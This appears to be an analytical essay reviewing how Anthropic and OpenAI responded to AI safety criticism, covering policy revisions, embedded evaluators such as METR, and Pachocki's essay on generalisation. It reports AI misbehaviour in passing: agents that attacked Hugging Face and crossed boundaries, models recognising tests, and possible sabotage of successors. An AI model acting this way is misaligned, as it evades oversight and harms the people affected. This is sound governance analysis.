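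In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The old pledge was weaker than many people believed, because the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless.

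### Conditions the company judges itself

Version 3.0 also introduced outside review of the Risk Reports, as critics had wanted. Review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers can't properly assess it. Anthropic's leadership decides whether the model is highly capable. Its executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to help oversee the company, decide whether the redactions are heavy enough to require review. In February Anthropic said none of its models required a review yet.

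"Highly capable" means, for now, that the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April, version 3.1 clarified that this referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) described the clarification as no significant change, but the two readings set quite different thresholds. If progress depended equally on researchers' productivity and on computing power, doubling productivity alone would speed it up by about 41% (√2 ≈ 1.41), and productivity would have to quadruple to double the rate of progress. An outsider who had taken the original wording to mean productivity would have expected a compulsory review much sooner.

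Some later changes went in the direction critics wanted. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, also from April, let the trust request an outside review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The board and the trust must explicitly approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed the policy's procedures, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Christiano signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, which shows why this promise matters.

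Anthropic's published Frontier Safety Roadmap partly replaces its earlier binding commitments with what it calls public goals, on which it says it will grade itself. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounties combined. Anthropic reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met this goal in October, almost three months before the target date. The goal was specific enough for Anthropic to fail, unlike OpenAI's computing pledge, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

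Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, stated that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework shortly before it sold shares to the public. On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement, "MisAnthropic". Its signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, they accused Anthropic of winning trust with its reputation for safety while stepping back from its commitments, including the pledge to pause. The center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. In its filings, Anthropic had described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. According to IBTimes UK's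 *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, it had also acknowledged that letting AI design its successors without supervision would not be safe.

Within two weeks, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic had voluntarily put off some releases because its safeguards against misuse were too weak, had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, and was moving more than 100 additional technical staff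 to safety and security work. The company also planned to try waiting 14 days before using its newest models to develop more powerful ones, and Amodei wanted the law to require a minimum of 60 to 90 days.

If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every 60 days, a 14-day wait would leave its developers without the newest one for about a quarter of the time, and a 60-day wait would keep them a full generation behind.

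Anthropic held back even after withdrawing its promise to do so. The delays may have had little to do with the November statement, since Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. They are better evidence of good faith than another essay would have been, and the old policy was meant to guarantee such delays. But Anthropic chose how long they would last and can shorten them. Critics who faulted the frameworks for not binding companies have a stronger case now than in 2023.

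### Evaluators inside the company

Outside checks have improved more than any other part of the record. In September 2026, the LessWrong contributor who wanted more pressure on developers gave a 10% chance that any leading company would, within a year, give up the right to approve what outside evaluators publish. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees.

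CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, and Anthropic can require redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some model architecture details. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive, without revealing what they cover. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risk.

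These terms are much better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI set the dates and the questions. That incident probably did more than any critic's essay to bring them about. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo gives three reasons such tests fall short. A misaligned model may do its worst damage inside the company before release, for instance by interfering with its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not examine. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Opus 4.6 often did in Apollo's tests. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

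The evaluation team's small size is the obvious weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and Krell pointed out that bank examiners work in teams and follow procedures established over decades. If the METR team could read a random 5% of the relevant records, it would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of seeing at least one trace of a problem that appears in 20 records, but only about a 14% chance if the problem appears in three. The team can improve those odds by asking staff where to look, but it will find widespread problems much more reliably than isolated ones.

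The other difficulty is independence. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. METR seems to meet that standard, since Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that it takes no money from AI companies. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as another embedded evaluator, is a harder case. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, which gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Tom's Hardware notes that some critics compare the arrangement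 to conflicts of interest in accounting and want government regulation instead.

The change is also mostly confined to one company. Altman backed Amodei's proposal in September, and ANI reported in "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development" that he pledged to match the commitment. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had not presented a plan by 19 October.

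### Conceding the hard part

*An Alien Mind*, Pachocki's essay of September 2026, nearly concedes the criticism that developers had left out the hardest part of alignment. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been set, from value alignment. An AI with value alignment holds to broad principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when it meets unfamiliar or hostile situations. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run. Goal alignment is more immediately useful because it includes following instructions and working with people, which a commercial product needs.

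He thinks the fundamental challenge is generalisation. As models get smarter, they work with more abstract ideas in situations less and less like their training, and developers can't be sure that the values they taught will carry over. This is the critics' third premise, that good behaviour in safe tests need not carry over to dangerous situations. He describes two families of training methods and a weakness in each.

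One family of methods rewards good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually by having an AI grade the model's actions against written principles. Pachocki says this can work very well on average but is brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but crossed other boundaries, which went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

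The other family of approaches uses what a model learned in pretraining, for instance by steering it towards the better-behaved characters it can imitate. Later training on very hard objectives can undermine this by teaching the model to distort its good-sounding reasoning to fit the goal. Soares describes a similar problem at a fictional company.

Pachocki also acknowledges that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, which is one of Lermen's reasons for expecting capability research to speed up first. He says too that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress", as Ngo charges, and gives RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring as examples.

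Pachocki names none of these critics, and the concession was only partly new, since OpenAI had said in 2023 that its techniques would not scale to superintelligence. His conclusion that no company can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer is new, as is the promise that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

Pachocki's remedy is still largely the one that critics objected to in 2022. OpenAI's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself. Pachocki says the company directs its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that he doesn't necessarily think a great acceleration is right for the field as a whole. He wants to combine automated alignment research with coordinated slowdowns. He thinks the strongest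 reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is defence against other people's AI, for example by securing critical computer systems, and he warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. But any developer that distrusts its rivals can give the same reason, so a company can't use it alone to decide when to stop.

### Verdicts

*Have we already lost?* (2026), an outside retrospective published in three parts on LessWrong in April, was gloomier than a list of revisions would suggest. It considered whether people working on AI safety had passed the point after which disaster is both likely and beyond their control. It concluded that they had not, but that the situation looked much worse than in 2024, and it put governance and policy plans first among the reasons. The retrospective appeared two months after Anthropic dropped its pledge and several months before METR's staff moved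 in, so it could take account of only the first change. It also assessed the danger itself, which can grow even when a company meets the criticism related to it.

| Criticism | Change in the text | Critics' argument acknowledged? | Change in practice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers don't compare their tools with simpler ones | DeepMind's team made the comparison a rule | In substance | Basic sparse autoencoder research lost its priority | Met |
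| Safety decisions ignore what models are inclined to do | Anthropic added a sabotage threshold and uses alignment assessments in its argument | Yes, including the limits of its tests | Regular Risk Reports, though models may recognise the tests | Partly met |
| Developers offer no overall argument for safety | Anthropic published one; OpenAI proposed safety cases | Yes | Anthropic's claims give likelihoods in words | Partly met |
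| Outsiders can't check what companies claim | Anthropic requires outside review, under conditions it judges itself | In substance | METR works inside Anthropic and can publish without approval; OpenAI had no plan by mid-October | Partly met |
| Developers left out the hardest part | Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge | Yes, without naming critics | Some pauses; OpenAI still relies on automated alignment research | Conceded without remedy |
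| Frontier safety frameworks don't bind anyone | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Yes; it accepts blame for the impression it gave | Voluntary delays, which Anthropic can end | Reversed |
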